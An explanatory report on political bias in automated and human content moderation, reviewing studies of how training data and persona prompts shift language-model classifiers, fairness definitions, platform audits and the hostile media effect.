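Moderation systems can disagree at random or because some of them have a political lean, meaning they tend to judge comments as people on one side of politics would. A lean can come from the text a language model learned from before it was trained to moderate, from the labelled comments used to teach it what to flag, or from the instructions a site gives it. An administrator can read the instructions and sample the labelled comments, but few sites can inspect the text the model first learned from, because the companies behind the largest models rarely publish it.

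### Partisan text before the labels

Developers usually build a classifier on top of a general language model, which has already learned from a large body of text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether the politics of that text affects what the finished classifier flags. They made four versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, by training it further on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They first removed any text that a hate speech classifier flagged, so the versions learned mostly from ordinary political writing. They then trained each version on the same labelled examples of hate speech.

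The researchers measured the models' political leanings with the political compass test, which scores responses to 62 statements from −10 to 10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (libertarian to authoritarian). Training on left-leaning Reddit forums moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. Most of the other shifts were small.

Even that six-point shift hardly affected how well the model detected hate speech overall. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful comments caught and the share of acceptable ones left alone. On one collection of comments, the original RoBERTa scored 88.74 percent and the version trained on left-leaning Reddit forums scored 88.78 percent. The right-leaning Reddit version had the lowest score, 88.34 percent. The versions differed more when the researchers compared results by targeted group.

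| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-trained versions did better than both right-trained ones on hate speech against Black, Muslim, LGBTQ+, Asian and Latino people and against women. Feng and colleagues also say the right-trained versions tended to do better on hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people. The evidence for that is thinner, because the claim holds for white people but the right-leaning Reddit version had the worst score of the four on men.

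Most of these gaps are only one or two points, and the paper gives no margin of error for individual groups, so any one gap could be noise. Chance is less likely to produce gaps in the same direction for six groups. The paper's examples are also plausible. Both right-trained versions missed a post complaining that the alt-right had been corrupted by people who support "race mixing with asians", and both left-trained versions missed a joke about priests abusing children, which the data labelled as hate speech against Christians.

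None of the ten groups is a political party, so the experiment doesn't show how any version would treat insults to Democrats or Republicans. Current language models also learn from far more text than RoBERTa did and are then trained further on human feedback, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about a model that a site might use today, though there is no obvious reason the mechanism would have disappeared.

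Feng and colleagues suggest combining versions of a model with different politics. Their combined system reached a balanced accuracy of 90.21 percent on the same collection, compared with 88.78 percent for the best single version. But they compared it only with single models, and combining several classifiers often improves accuracy even if they all have the same politics, so the gain may have had little to do with political variety.

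### Acceptable examples from one side

A classifier also needs examples of acceptable comments. If these come mostly from one side of politics, it can learn to treat the other side's vocabulary as a sign of abuse, much as early toxicity classifiers did with the word "gay".

Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, deliberately introduced political bias into training data. From 15,567 German tweets that people had labelled offensive or acceptable, they kept the 5,147 offensive ones and replaced the rest with tweets from a left-wing network, a right-wing network or a general sample of German Twitter. To find the networks, they chose seven accounts on each side, including politicians, party youth organisations and an extremist group, and looked for users who had retweeted at least four of the seven. They matched the topics across the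 three sets so that the classifiers wouldn't differ merely because one side talked more about a subject such as refugees.

The classifier trained on the general sample had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 84.8 percent, compared with 83.1 percent for the left-trained classifier and 78.7 percent for the right-trained one. Wich and colleagues say that their experiment can't show that right-wing data does more damage. The offensive tweets may have come mostly from the right. If so, the right-trained classifier had a harder task, because its acceptable and offensive examples used similar words.

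These scores also don't measure how each classifier would treat comments from the other side, which a political comment section would contain too. The researchers tested each classifier on tweets held back from its own collection, so the acceptable tweets were left-wing in the left-trained classifier's test and right-wing in the right-trained classifier's test.

Two tweets that the researchers examined closely show what could go wrong. The first said that Angela Merkel would have been history long ago if the people could elect the chancellor directly. The second said that all "Gutmenschen" would say yes because they know it won't happen. "Gutmensch" is a sneering word for a do-gooder, used mostly by people on the right. The table shows the probability each classifier assigned to each tweet being offensive.

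| Tweet | Human label | Left-trained | General sample | Right-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | Acceptable | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| "Gutmenschen" | Offensive | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The Merkel tweet is a plain political opinion. The left-trained classifier scored it so high partly because the German word for "chancellor" appeared only in the offensive tweets in its training data. A site that used this classifier and removed everything above 0.8 would delete the tweet. The site would publish the "Gutmenschen" tweet with either classifier, though the right-trained one scored it much lower.

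Wich and colleagues picked the two tweets at random from those the politically trained classifiers got wrong, so the tweets illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often the classifiers err. The researchers also assumed that every tweet from the two networks was acceptable, because other members would otherwise have reported it. That assumption is weak because they had built the networks partly around extremist accounts. Their classifiers probably learned to treat some abuse as acceptable. A newspaper that trained a classifier on its own approved comments would be less likely to have this problem.

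Labels can give a classifier a political slant even if the comments are balanced, because conservatives and liberals rate some posts differently. Wich and colleagues say it would be better to have people of different politics label the same data and then compare the resulting classifiers. That would separate the effect of the raters' judgements from that of the tweets' vocabulary, which their own experiment couldn't do.

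### Prompts with a political persona

A site that uses a large language model can give it a political lean without training it, by telling it in the prompt whose point of view to take. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, measured how much this can change the model's verdicts. They had six open models take the political compass test as each of 200,000 invented people, described in phrases such as "a socialist advocate who argues that free trade perpetuates inequality and exploitation". For each model, they picked the 400 personas with the most extreme and clear-cut results, 100 from each corner of the compass.

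Next, the models judged 10,000 general comments, some of them hate speech, as each persona would. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the study, had an average accuracy of 0.783 with a persona in the prompt and 0.780 without one.

The model flagged 31.5 percent of the comments when given authoritarian-right personas and 36.7 percent when given libertarian-left ones. These rates and the reported precision imply that, with the libertarian-left personas, it flagged about 210 more hateful comments and about 310 more acceptable ones. The additional correct flags offset most of the additional mistakes, so accuracy fell by only one point, from 0.789 to 0.779.

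The effect was much larger on comments about politics. Civelli and colleagues tested this with 688 Reddit comments that attacked political groups and that people had labelled hateful. They used a separate set of 200 far-left and 200 far-right personas, selected on the economic scale alone. The table gives the share of comments that Llama-3.1-70B flagged, and odds ratios for that model and two others.

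| Group attacked | Left personas, Llama 70B | Right personas, Llama 70B | Odds ratio, Llama 70B | Odds ratio, Qwen 32B | Odds ratio, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.77 |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.54 |

An odds ratio compares two groups by their odds, meaning the number of times something happens for each time it doesn't. Left personas flagged 69.6 percent of the attacks on liberals and passed 30.4 percent, so their odds of flagging were 69.6 / 30.4, or about 2.29. The odds for right personas were 51.0 / 49.0, or about 1.04. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that right personas flagged more. Left personas were about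 1.4 times as likely as right personas to flag an attack (69.6 / 51.0), not 2.2 times, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages.

With the two larger models, the personas on each side flagged more attacks on their own side than the opposing personas did. With the smallest model, the left personas flagged more comments than the right personas whichever group was under attack, so the model seems to have treated "left-wing" as an instruction to be stricter with everyone rather than to favor one side. The study tested only three text models from two families, so it can't establish that size caused the difference.

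Personas on the same side also disagreed with each other a good deal. On the political comments, agreement (kappa) between two Llama-3.1-70B personas averaged 0.58 when they were on the same side and 0.41 when they weren't. On the general comments, it averaged 0.88 for personas from the same corner and 0.84 for personas from different corners. A persona's politics therefore mattered most for political comments, but other details of its description mattered too.

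### From extreme personas to ordinary sites

The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) presents these results as a sign of bias in AI moderation generally. Gianluca Demartini, who led the team, warns of a risk that language models will lean towards certain perspectives when they identify hateful comments. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a prompt can steer these models. The researchers deliberately chose extreme personas, and the prompt told the model to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview", so a model that did this was following its instructions. The political results also compare left personas with right ones and not with an ordinary prompt, so they don't show which way the model leans without a persona.

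All 688 political comments had been labelled hateful, so the only possible mistake was failing to flag one. People who complain of political bias, however, have usually had a comment removed that they consider acceptable, such as "Abortion should be illegal in every state". The researchers would have needed to include harmless political comments to find out whether a far-left or far-right persona would flag one like that.

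Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, found an even sharper split between personas. They asked models to judge roughly 300 tweets about the 2020 American election from the viewpoint of a far-right conservative, a moderate conservative, a centrist or a progressive. With DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering, the correlation between far-right and progressive verdicts ranged from −0.37 to 0.01. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without that step, gave similar verdicts for all four personas.

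Some of the split came from the prompts, which described how each person reacts to tweets as well as what they believe. The moderate conservative, for example, "dislikes extreme rhetoric from both sides" and might find vulgar tweets offensive even if they come from the right. The model could apply that description without any bias of its own about conservatives.

A site is more likely to tell its moderation software to act as a friendly community manager than as a far-right activist, but even a description with no politics in it can change the verdicts. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, gave four open models personas based on Myers-Briggs personality types and found substantial differences in what they labelled as hate speech. An administrator can check for this by running a few hundred old comments with and without the description and reading the ones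 where the verdict changes.

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared models that had gone through heavy safety alignment, meaning training to avoid harmful output, with "uncensored" models that had little of it. In this test, the aligned models judged hate speech more accurately (69.0 percent against 64.1 percent), and political personas changed their verdicts less. People sometimes argue the opposite, that uncensored models would be more objective because nobody has taught them what to disapprove of.

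The size of the accuracy gap is uncertain. In Selvaganapathy and Nasim's 2025 preprint, the aligned models scored 78.7 percent and the gap was 14.6 points, but in the published paper the gap was 4.9 points. The models may also differ in more than their safety training, and the researchers say their results describe the models as people deploy them, not the effect of alignment alone.

Resistance to personas helps protect a site against a slanted prompt, but it doesn't make a model neutral. If an aligned model already leans one way, telling it to judge from another point of view will do less to correct it. All the models also had serious trouble with irony and were overconfident, so a site that let a model act alone whenever it reported high confidence would leave many of its errors unreviewed.

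### Chat answers and moderation verdicts

AI companies also test their models for political bias, but mostly by looking at how they answer questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT shouldn't be biased in any direction and describes an automated test of its answers. According to MediaPost, biased answers usually expressed a political opinion as the model's own, covered one side more fully or amplified the emotion in the user's question.

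Anthropic has published political bias results for each of its models since February 2025. As it described in detail that November, it sends a model pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite political sides, and another model compares and grades the responses. The result can depend on which model does the grading. Anthropic repeated the grading on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5, according to its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. The two graders differed most about Meta's Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer was polite but didn't do what the user asked.

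Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models' chat answers on contentious topics. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested chat answers about governments. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that some widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression.

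These tests matter to people who ask chatbots about politics, but they don't show how the same models would moderate comments. A chatbot asked about abortion can set out both positions or decline to take one, whereas a moderator has to publish, hold or remove each comment. A model could write equally good essays for both sides and still flag "Abortion is murder" more often than "Abortion bans kill women". Or it could favour one side when asked its opinion, yet apply a rule against insults evenly. To find out, a site would have to test the model on comments, using the site's own policy, and count the mistakes on each side.

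*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a model's answers predict its verdicts. The researchers gave the political compass test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages and with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average. But the results changed with the phrasing, the language, and whether the model could explain itself before choosing an answer, so a score from a single version of the questionnaire is weak evidence of a model's lean.

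The models also followed some political instructions better than others. When Debevc and colleagues asked them to adopt an authoritarian left-wing persona, about three-quarters of their answers to economic questions moved left, but slightly under half of their answers to social questions became more authoritarian. In one case, Gemma rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitating criminals despite the persona.

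The researchers then used the same kinds of persona for detecting hate speech. The persona had a modest effect, smaller than the effect of the model's size or the group the comment attacked, and a model's place on the compass didn't simply predict how its verdicts would be biased. A site also can't choose a neutral moderator by picking a model that scores near the centre. The smallest Gemma model scored there because its answers leaned left or right about as often as they would by chance.

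## What counts as political bias and what audits have found

A model's answers to a political questionnaire are a poor guide to how it moderates comments, so a test for bias has to examine its moderation decisions. The simplest test counts the comments removed from each side. But people can agree on the counts and still disagree about whether they show bias, because they define bias differently.

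### Equal removal rates or equal treatment

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, took two definitions from research on fairness in algorithms. Independence means that a site removes the same share of each side's comments. Separation means that it removes the same share of each side's comments among those that equally deserve removal. In symbols:

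Independence: P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)

Separation: P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

P is a probability, the vertical bar means "given", and J stands for everything that could justify a removal, such as hate speech. If breaking a rule is the only justification, separation means the software has the same recall and the same false positive rate for both sides.

Suppose sides A and B each post 10,000 comments, and 4 percent of A's and 2 percent of B's break a rule. For both sides, the software catches 80 percent of the rule-breaking comments and wrongly removes 3 percent of the acceptable ones.

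| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that break a rule | 400 | 200 |
| Rule-breaking comments removed | 320 | 160 |
| Acceptable comments removed | 288 | 294 |
| All comments removed | 608 (6.1%) | 454 (4.5%) |

Separation holds here, because the software treats equally bad comments alike. Independence fails, because A loses about a third more comments than B.

No useful filter could satisfy both definitions in this case. Let v be the share of a side's comments that break a rule, R the filter's recall and F its false positive rate. The filter removes a share F + v(R − F) of that side's comments. If R and F are the same for both sides but v differs, the removal rates match only when R equals F, which means the filter removes acceptable comments at the same rate as rule-breaking ones.

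To achieve independence, a site would have to apply different standards to A and B. It could let more of A's rule-breaking comments through, cutting recall for A from 80 to about 42 percent, or delete another 154 acceptable comments from B, raising B's false positive rate from 3 to 4.6 percent.

B's supporters could complain about the original filter too. About 65 percent of their deleted comments broke no rule, compared with 47 percent of A's. As in the earlier examples, mistakes make up a larger share of removals for the side that breaks the rules less often. Someone who checked the deleted comments for errors could therefore conclude that the site was unfair to B, while someone who counted deletions could conclude that it was unfair to A.

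Jiang and his co-authors prefer separation for judging moderation, since sites mean to remove comments for their content and one side may post more offending comments. That seems right, but separation can only be tested once somebody has decided which comments deserve removal.

### The same removals with different labels

Suppose the removals in the example stay the same, but a second panel reviews A's 400 violations and judges half of them to be legitimate political comments. The software had removed 80 percent of those 200 comments, so 160 removals that were correct under the first labels are now false flags. In total, the software has wrongly removed 448 of A's 9,800 acceptable comments, or 4.6 percent, while B's rate is still 3 percent. By the second panel's labels, both sides break the rules equally often and the software is biased against A.

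Whether two panels would differ that much depends on the rule. Solomon and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans prioritised removing the same kinds of hate speech, although about 40 to 45 percent of participants opposed removing it even when it targeted traditionally marginalised groups. Panels are more likely to split by party over comments like the one calling covid warnings fear-mongering, which offended Democrats but not Republicans.

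Separation is also measured against the site's own rules, so a newspaper could ban all criticism of the governor and still satisfy it by enforcing the ban consistently.

Some communities come close to having partisan rules. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) drew on 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 Reddit communities. One of the eight widely shared norms it identified concerned views about Donald Trump, but some communities removed comments supporting him and others removed comments opposing him. A forum for Trump's supporters can reasonably exclude his opponents. But a newspaper that trained its filter on that forum's removals would apply a political rule it had never adopted.

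### Missing comments on YouTube

In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) tested the complaint that YouTube is more likely to remove conservative comments. Of the 84,068 comments they studied, collected from 258 political videos in January 2018, about 3 percent had disappeared by June. They judged each video's political lean by whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter were more likely to share links to the publisher's website.

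Under right-leaning videos, 4.20 percent of comments had disappeared, compared with 2.35 percent under left-leaning ones. The complaint was therefore correct under the independence definition, at least for the political leaning of the videos.

The researchers then tried to compare similar comments. They used a comment's other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to come from a right-leaning video, and matched it with the two comments from the other side that had the closest estimates. These characteristics included the video's views, likes and dislikes, whether its publisher was politically extreme, whether fact-checkers had found the video false, and whether the comment contained words from eight lists, one of them for swearing and slurs. After matching, the removal rates were 2.52 percent on the right and 2.51 percent on the left. Given the margin of error, the true difference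 could be as large as about 0.17 percentage points in either direction, or 7 percent of the removal rate.

This is good evidence that the raw gap exaggerated any bias against the right. It is weaker evidence that there was no bias, partly because the political lean is that of the video, not the commenter. Liberals also comment on conservative videos, often to argue. Suppose conservatives write 70 percent of the comments under right-leaning videos and 30 percent of those under left-leaning ones, and liberals write the rest. If YouTube removed 3 percent of conservatives' comments and 2 percent of equally acceptable comments from liberals, it would remove 2.7 percent of comments under right-leaning videos and 2.3 percent under left-leaning ones. The removal rate would be 50 percent higher for conservatives than for liberals, but only 17 percent higher under right-leaning videos than under left-leaning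 ones.

Nobody outside YouTube knows whether YouTube's software, one of its employees, the channel's owner or the commenter removed each comment. Jiang and his co-authors simulated commenters randomly deleting up to half of the missing comments themselves, and the left-right result held. But channel owners probably don't delete at random. If owners on each side deleted their opponents' comments, both sides could lose comments for political reasons without any gap appearing between left-leaning and right-leaning videos.

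The control for language was also crude. A word list scores a comment that swears about a tax the same as one that swears at another user, and it misses threats made in ordinary words. If comments on one side's videos contained more abuse that the lists missed, the matched comments wouldn't have been equally abusive.

Some of the other controls could hide bias. The researchers compared videos with similar dislike rates because videos with many dislikes may attract more people who report comments. But if political opponents were organising both the dislikes and the reports, that comparison would treat the effect of their campaign as a justified difference.

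Extreme channels raise a similar problem. After matching, comments under videos from politically extreme channels were about 50 percent more likely to disappear than those under videos from moderate ones, and the researchers observed more of the extreme channels on the right. They count extremeness as a possible justification because extreme videos are more likely to call for violence or spread conspiracy theories. But a polite commenter on such a video could reasonably object to losing a comment because of what the channel published.

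The fact-checks are a real example of the relabelling problem. Jiang and his co-authors simulated the effect of fact-checkers being unfair to one side. Slight unfairness didn't change their result. But when they assumed that fact-checkers had been very harsh on the right, so that even conservative videos rated "half true" should have counted as true, the moderation also appeared biased against the right. They don't endorse that assumption, but someone who does could reach the opposite conclusion about YouTube from the same deleted comments.

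The study's main limitation for judging software is its timing, because it included only comments that were still online in January 2018. YouTube's filter for the two Chinese phrases deleted comments within about 15 seconds, and a comparison of two snapshots taken months apart would miss almost all the removals made by a filter that fast. The study therefore covers late removals, by whatever method, much better than automatic filtering at the moment of posting.

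### Reddit's human moderators

The evidence of political bias is clearer for human moderators. *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) estimated the political leanings behind comments that volunteer moderators had removed from Reddit, using a dataset covering 1.2 million users. It found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own.

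Dataconomy (2024) reported that the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62 on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). The evidence of bias is that removals depended on whether the moderator and the comment were on opposite sides. The four-point gap alone doesn't show bias, since a Democrat can moderate fairly. Huang says in Godfrey's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (2024) that biased moderation is "not limited to any one side". Because the moderators lean left on average, conservatives probably meet an opposing moderator more often than liberals do.

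The removals also seem to have discouraged users from posting about politics. Huang and his co-authors found that users who had lost comments went on to post less about politics in the same community than similar users who had not. In a simulation, biased removals made communities more one-sided. An audit that counted only deleted comments would miss the comments that users were discouraged from writing.

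Comments that oppose a moderator's politics may be ruder than comments that agree, because people arguing against most of a forum are often angry or trying to provoke. To show that a moderator is reacting to the politics and not just the rudeness, a study has to compare equally rude comments. Experiments make this easier because the researchers choose the comments. Nautilus describes one in which people decided which political comments to delete. Those who identified very strongly with their cause deleted almost 30 percent of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16 percent of those they found more agreeable. People less attached to their cause deleted about 20 percent of each.

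The experiment suggests that a site could avoid much of this bias by choosing its moderators carefully. Volunteers for a political forum may well be strongly attached to a cause.

The size of the effect in real communities is less certain. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a debate group on Ravelry, a website for knitters, which found that moderators removed unpopular opinions more often, but that the effect was negligible compared with the overall level of moderation. The group may have had better moderators than those on Reddit, or it may have tolerated more argument because it was set up for debate.

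### Suspended accounts and misleading posts

Some of the best-known evidence about political bias concerns account suspensions. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Trump and half supporting Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences in platform enforcement* (2024).

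The two groups had also behaved differently before the election. The Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites, based on eight professional fact-checkers' ratings of the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Critics of earlier studies had objected that fact-checkers lean left, so Mosleh and his colleagues also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The result was much the same. It held even when only Republicans did the rating, according to Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*.

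This answers the relabelling problem well, because if conservatives share more links to sites that other conservatives distrust, partisan disagreement about which sites are reliable can't explain the difference. The ratings apply to whole news sites, though, and an unreliable site sometimes publishes a true story.

It is harder to say how much of the suspension gap the links explain. The nine months included the attack on the US Capitol and its aftermath, when Twitter had other reasons to suspend people. Macpherson notes that the Trump group's accounts also looked more likely to be bots. The researchers conclude only that unequal suspensions don't show bias when the two groups behave differently, and they don't rule bias out.

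A later audit used the judgements of X users rather than those of fact-checkers or the platform. On X, users can write notes explaining why a post is misleading, and other users vote on whether each note is helpful. The software publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, and it does not remove the post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024.

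| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes that voters rated helpful | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Number of notes rated helpful | 5,911 | 13,658 |

Republicans received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats, but they weren't posting more overall. In a random sample of posts, Democrats still outnumbered Republicans, though the gap had narrowed since Elon Musk bought the company.

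The first row of the table could be explained by more Democrats writing notes and looking for Republican mistakes, but that doesn't easily explain the second row. If Democrats had been proposing notes on Republican posts indiscriminately, voters should have rejected a larger share of those notes, but they accepted a larger share. Of the 1,011 notes users proposed on Joe Biden's posts, for example, voters rated only 13 helpful.

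The test isn't perfect, because voters judge the note as well as the post. If notes on Democrats' posts tended to be worse, misleading posts by Democrats would more often have gone without a published note. Voters also couldn't judge posts for which nobody proposed a note. This is still the strongest evidence in these audits that the two sides behave differently, because a note is published only when people who usually disagree both support it.

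Renault and his co-authors' results are about misleading claims, but most comment moderation concerns insults and hostility. A side that shares more false stories doesn't necessarily write ruder comments. If a newspaper's filter deletes more comments from conservatives, the newspaper can't use these results to justify the difference unless its rule is about false claims.

### What conservative, transgender and Black users lost

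Removal rates also give little information about what people had posted. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*, asked 909 Americans whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

| Group | Content removed | Account removed |
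|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |

Conservatives lost content more often than moderates, but only slightly more often than liberals. With 155 people in the two conservative groups, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. The gap in lost accounts was larger. Sixteen percent of Black participants had lost an account, compared with 10 percent of white participants, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they lost content.

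The question's wording may have raised the conservatives' figures. It counted only removals that people disagreed with, and Republicans in other surveys want platforms to remove less. If a site removed equally bad posts from a Democrat and a Republican, the Republican might be more likely to report the removal in the survey.

A second survey asked 207 people from the three groups what content they had lost, and two of the researchers compared the answers with the sites' rules. Similar shares of each group mentioned losing political content (24 percent of conservatives, 23 percent of transgender participants and 21 percent of Black participants). Other losses differed by group. 20 percent of conservatives had lost posts the researchers considered clearly false, often about covid, and 10 percent had lost hate speech. 21 percent of transgender participants had lost content as "adult" although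 it seemed to follow the rules, and 15 percent had lost criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people. 11 percent of Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice.

Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives often lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black users more often lost posts that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. The examples partly support this. One conservative had written "I hate LGBT", which Facebook's rules clearly prohibited, and a site had removed a transgender participant's cat videos after flagging them as sexual.

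Other examples are harder to classify. One conservative had shared a video of doctors who disagreed with the press about hydroxychloroquine, a drug that some people promoted as a covid treatment. The researchers couldn't see the posts and worked from people's descriptions. They also disclose that they are all liberal, and they tried to reduce the effect of their own politics by considering answers independently of the participants' politics. Having conservatives classify the same answers would show how much the conclusion depends on who classifies them.

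The survey also shows a weakness in comparing only left with right. Of the 151 transgender participants, just 10 were conservative. A filter could therefore be unfair to both transgender people and conservatives, wrongly deleting their posts, and still have similar overall error rates for left and right.

### Different behaviour doesn't rule out bias

People who believe the bias is real can point to the Reddit study and the deletion experiment, in which people removed more of what they disagreed with. Software can learn from such decisions, and laboratory tests show that training data and prompts can give it a political lean. Those who see bias can also argue that studies finding none rely on fact-checks, dislikes or labels that may themselves be biased.

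The opposing argument is that a neutral rule produces unequal removals whenever one side breaks it more often. Politically balanced groups of judges and users voting on X both found that one side posted misleading material more often, so raw removal counts are very weak evidence of bias. Macpherson, who works for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, reviewed eight years of research and found little empirical evidence that platforms disproportionately moderate conservatives for their views.

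Some of the research in her review is about reach, such as a finding that right-leaning pages did well on Facebook. This doesn't address the complaint about removals, because a popular page can still have acceptable comments removed. She also writes that automated systems can't understand political affiliation, but they can be biased without understanding it. The German classifier that flagged the tweet about Angela Merkel had learned to associate the word "chancellor" with offensive tweets.

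Different behaviour and bias can both contribute to a gap in removals. In the first example, A lost 154 more comments than B because it broke the rules more often. If the software also wrongly removed 4 percent of A's acceptable comments instead of 3 percent, A would lose another 96 to bias, for a total of 250 extra removals. A would still have broken the rules more often, but that wouldn't justify the 96 wrongful removals.

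None of these audits separates the effects of software from those of human decisions. Software or people could have removed YouTube's missing comments and suspended the Twitter accounts, and the survey participants could only guess who had removed their posts. The Reddit study and the deletion experiment examined people's decisions, although Reddit's moderators also use bots. On X, people judge the notes and software combines their votes. The clearest evidence of bias is therefore about human moderators, while the evidence that software can be politically biased comes mostly from laboratory tests.

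Haimson and colleagues mention one internal company test, in which Facebook researchers found in 2019 that a proposed automated system for Instagram was 50 percent more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. The test compared raw rates by race, so it shows a failure of independence but doesn't show whether separation also failed. According to the same account, managers stopped the research and later introduced a similar set of rules without testing it for racial bias.

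Even a filter that passed both tests could change which side takes part. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, explore this with a mathematical model, not data. In the model, people dislike toxic posts and any post from the other side, even a polite one. When a site removes toxic posts, readers see more of the polite ones. On a forum where 80 percent of readers support side A, a polite comment that gains ten readers gains about eight from A and two from B. The added readers mostly bring more approval if the author is on side A and more hostility if the author is on side B.

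If the forum is lopsided enough and the two sides dislike each other enough, B's polite authors write less and A's write more. The site has removed only toxic comments and applied the same standard to everyone, but B's supporters now find fewer comments they agree with. Nobody has yet shown how often this happens on real sites. Huang and his co-authors found that people post less about politics after having a comment removed. That is a different cause, but it makes it more plausible that moderation affects what people choose to write.

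## Why people perceive bias and what it does to trust

People form opinions about whether a site is fair even though a commenter usually knows only that one comment has gone, while an audit can compare thousands. Perceived bias is the belief that moderation favours one side, and it can be right, wrong or partly right. For instance, comments under right-leaning YouTube videos disappeared more often, but the gap vanished when Jiang and colleagues compared similar comments.

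### Opposite complaints about the same news

In September 1982, militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and people argued fiercely about how much Israel was to blame. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre. Sixty-eight described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 as fair.

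| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 to 9) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel judged favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel judged unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each group of partisans thought the programmes favoured the other side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, and Vallone and his co-authors proposed two mechanisms for it. Partisans may agree about what a programme contains but judge it by different standards. A viewer who is sure that Israel was mostly to blame will see equal time for both sides as favouring Israel. Partisans may also notice or remember different things, which would explain why the two groups gave such different counts of favourable references.

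Both mechanisms could easily be at work in a comment section. Two readers might agree that a site removed 50 comments from each side, yet one might call that unfair because she thinks the other side writes most of the abuse. Or each reader might better remember the deletions from their own side.

On every measure in the table, the neutral students were closer to the pro-Israeli ones, so the coverage may have been somewhat critical of Israel, and the experiment doesn't show that both groups were equally wrong. For the same reason, a site can't take complaints from both sides as proof that it is neutral. Strong partisans on both sides will probably complain whether moderation is fair or favours one of them.

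People with weaker feelings may see no bias. The researchers had phoned 160 voters just before the 1980 US presidential election, and 66 percent thought the media had been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89 percent thought it hurt their own candidate. Later pilot studies, mostly with people who didn't care much about either candidate, found no general tendency to see coverage as hostile. In the Beirut study, partisans who said they knew more about the events saw more bias. So the readers most involved in an argument, who also write many of the comments, are probably the most likely to suspect a comment section of bias.

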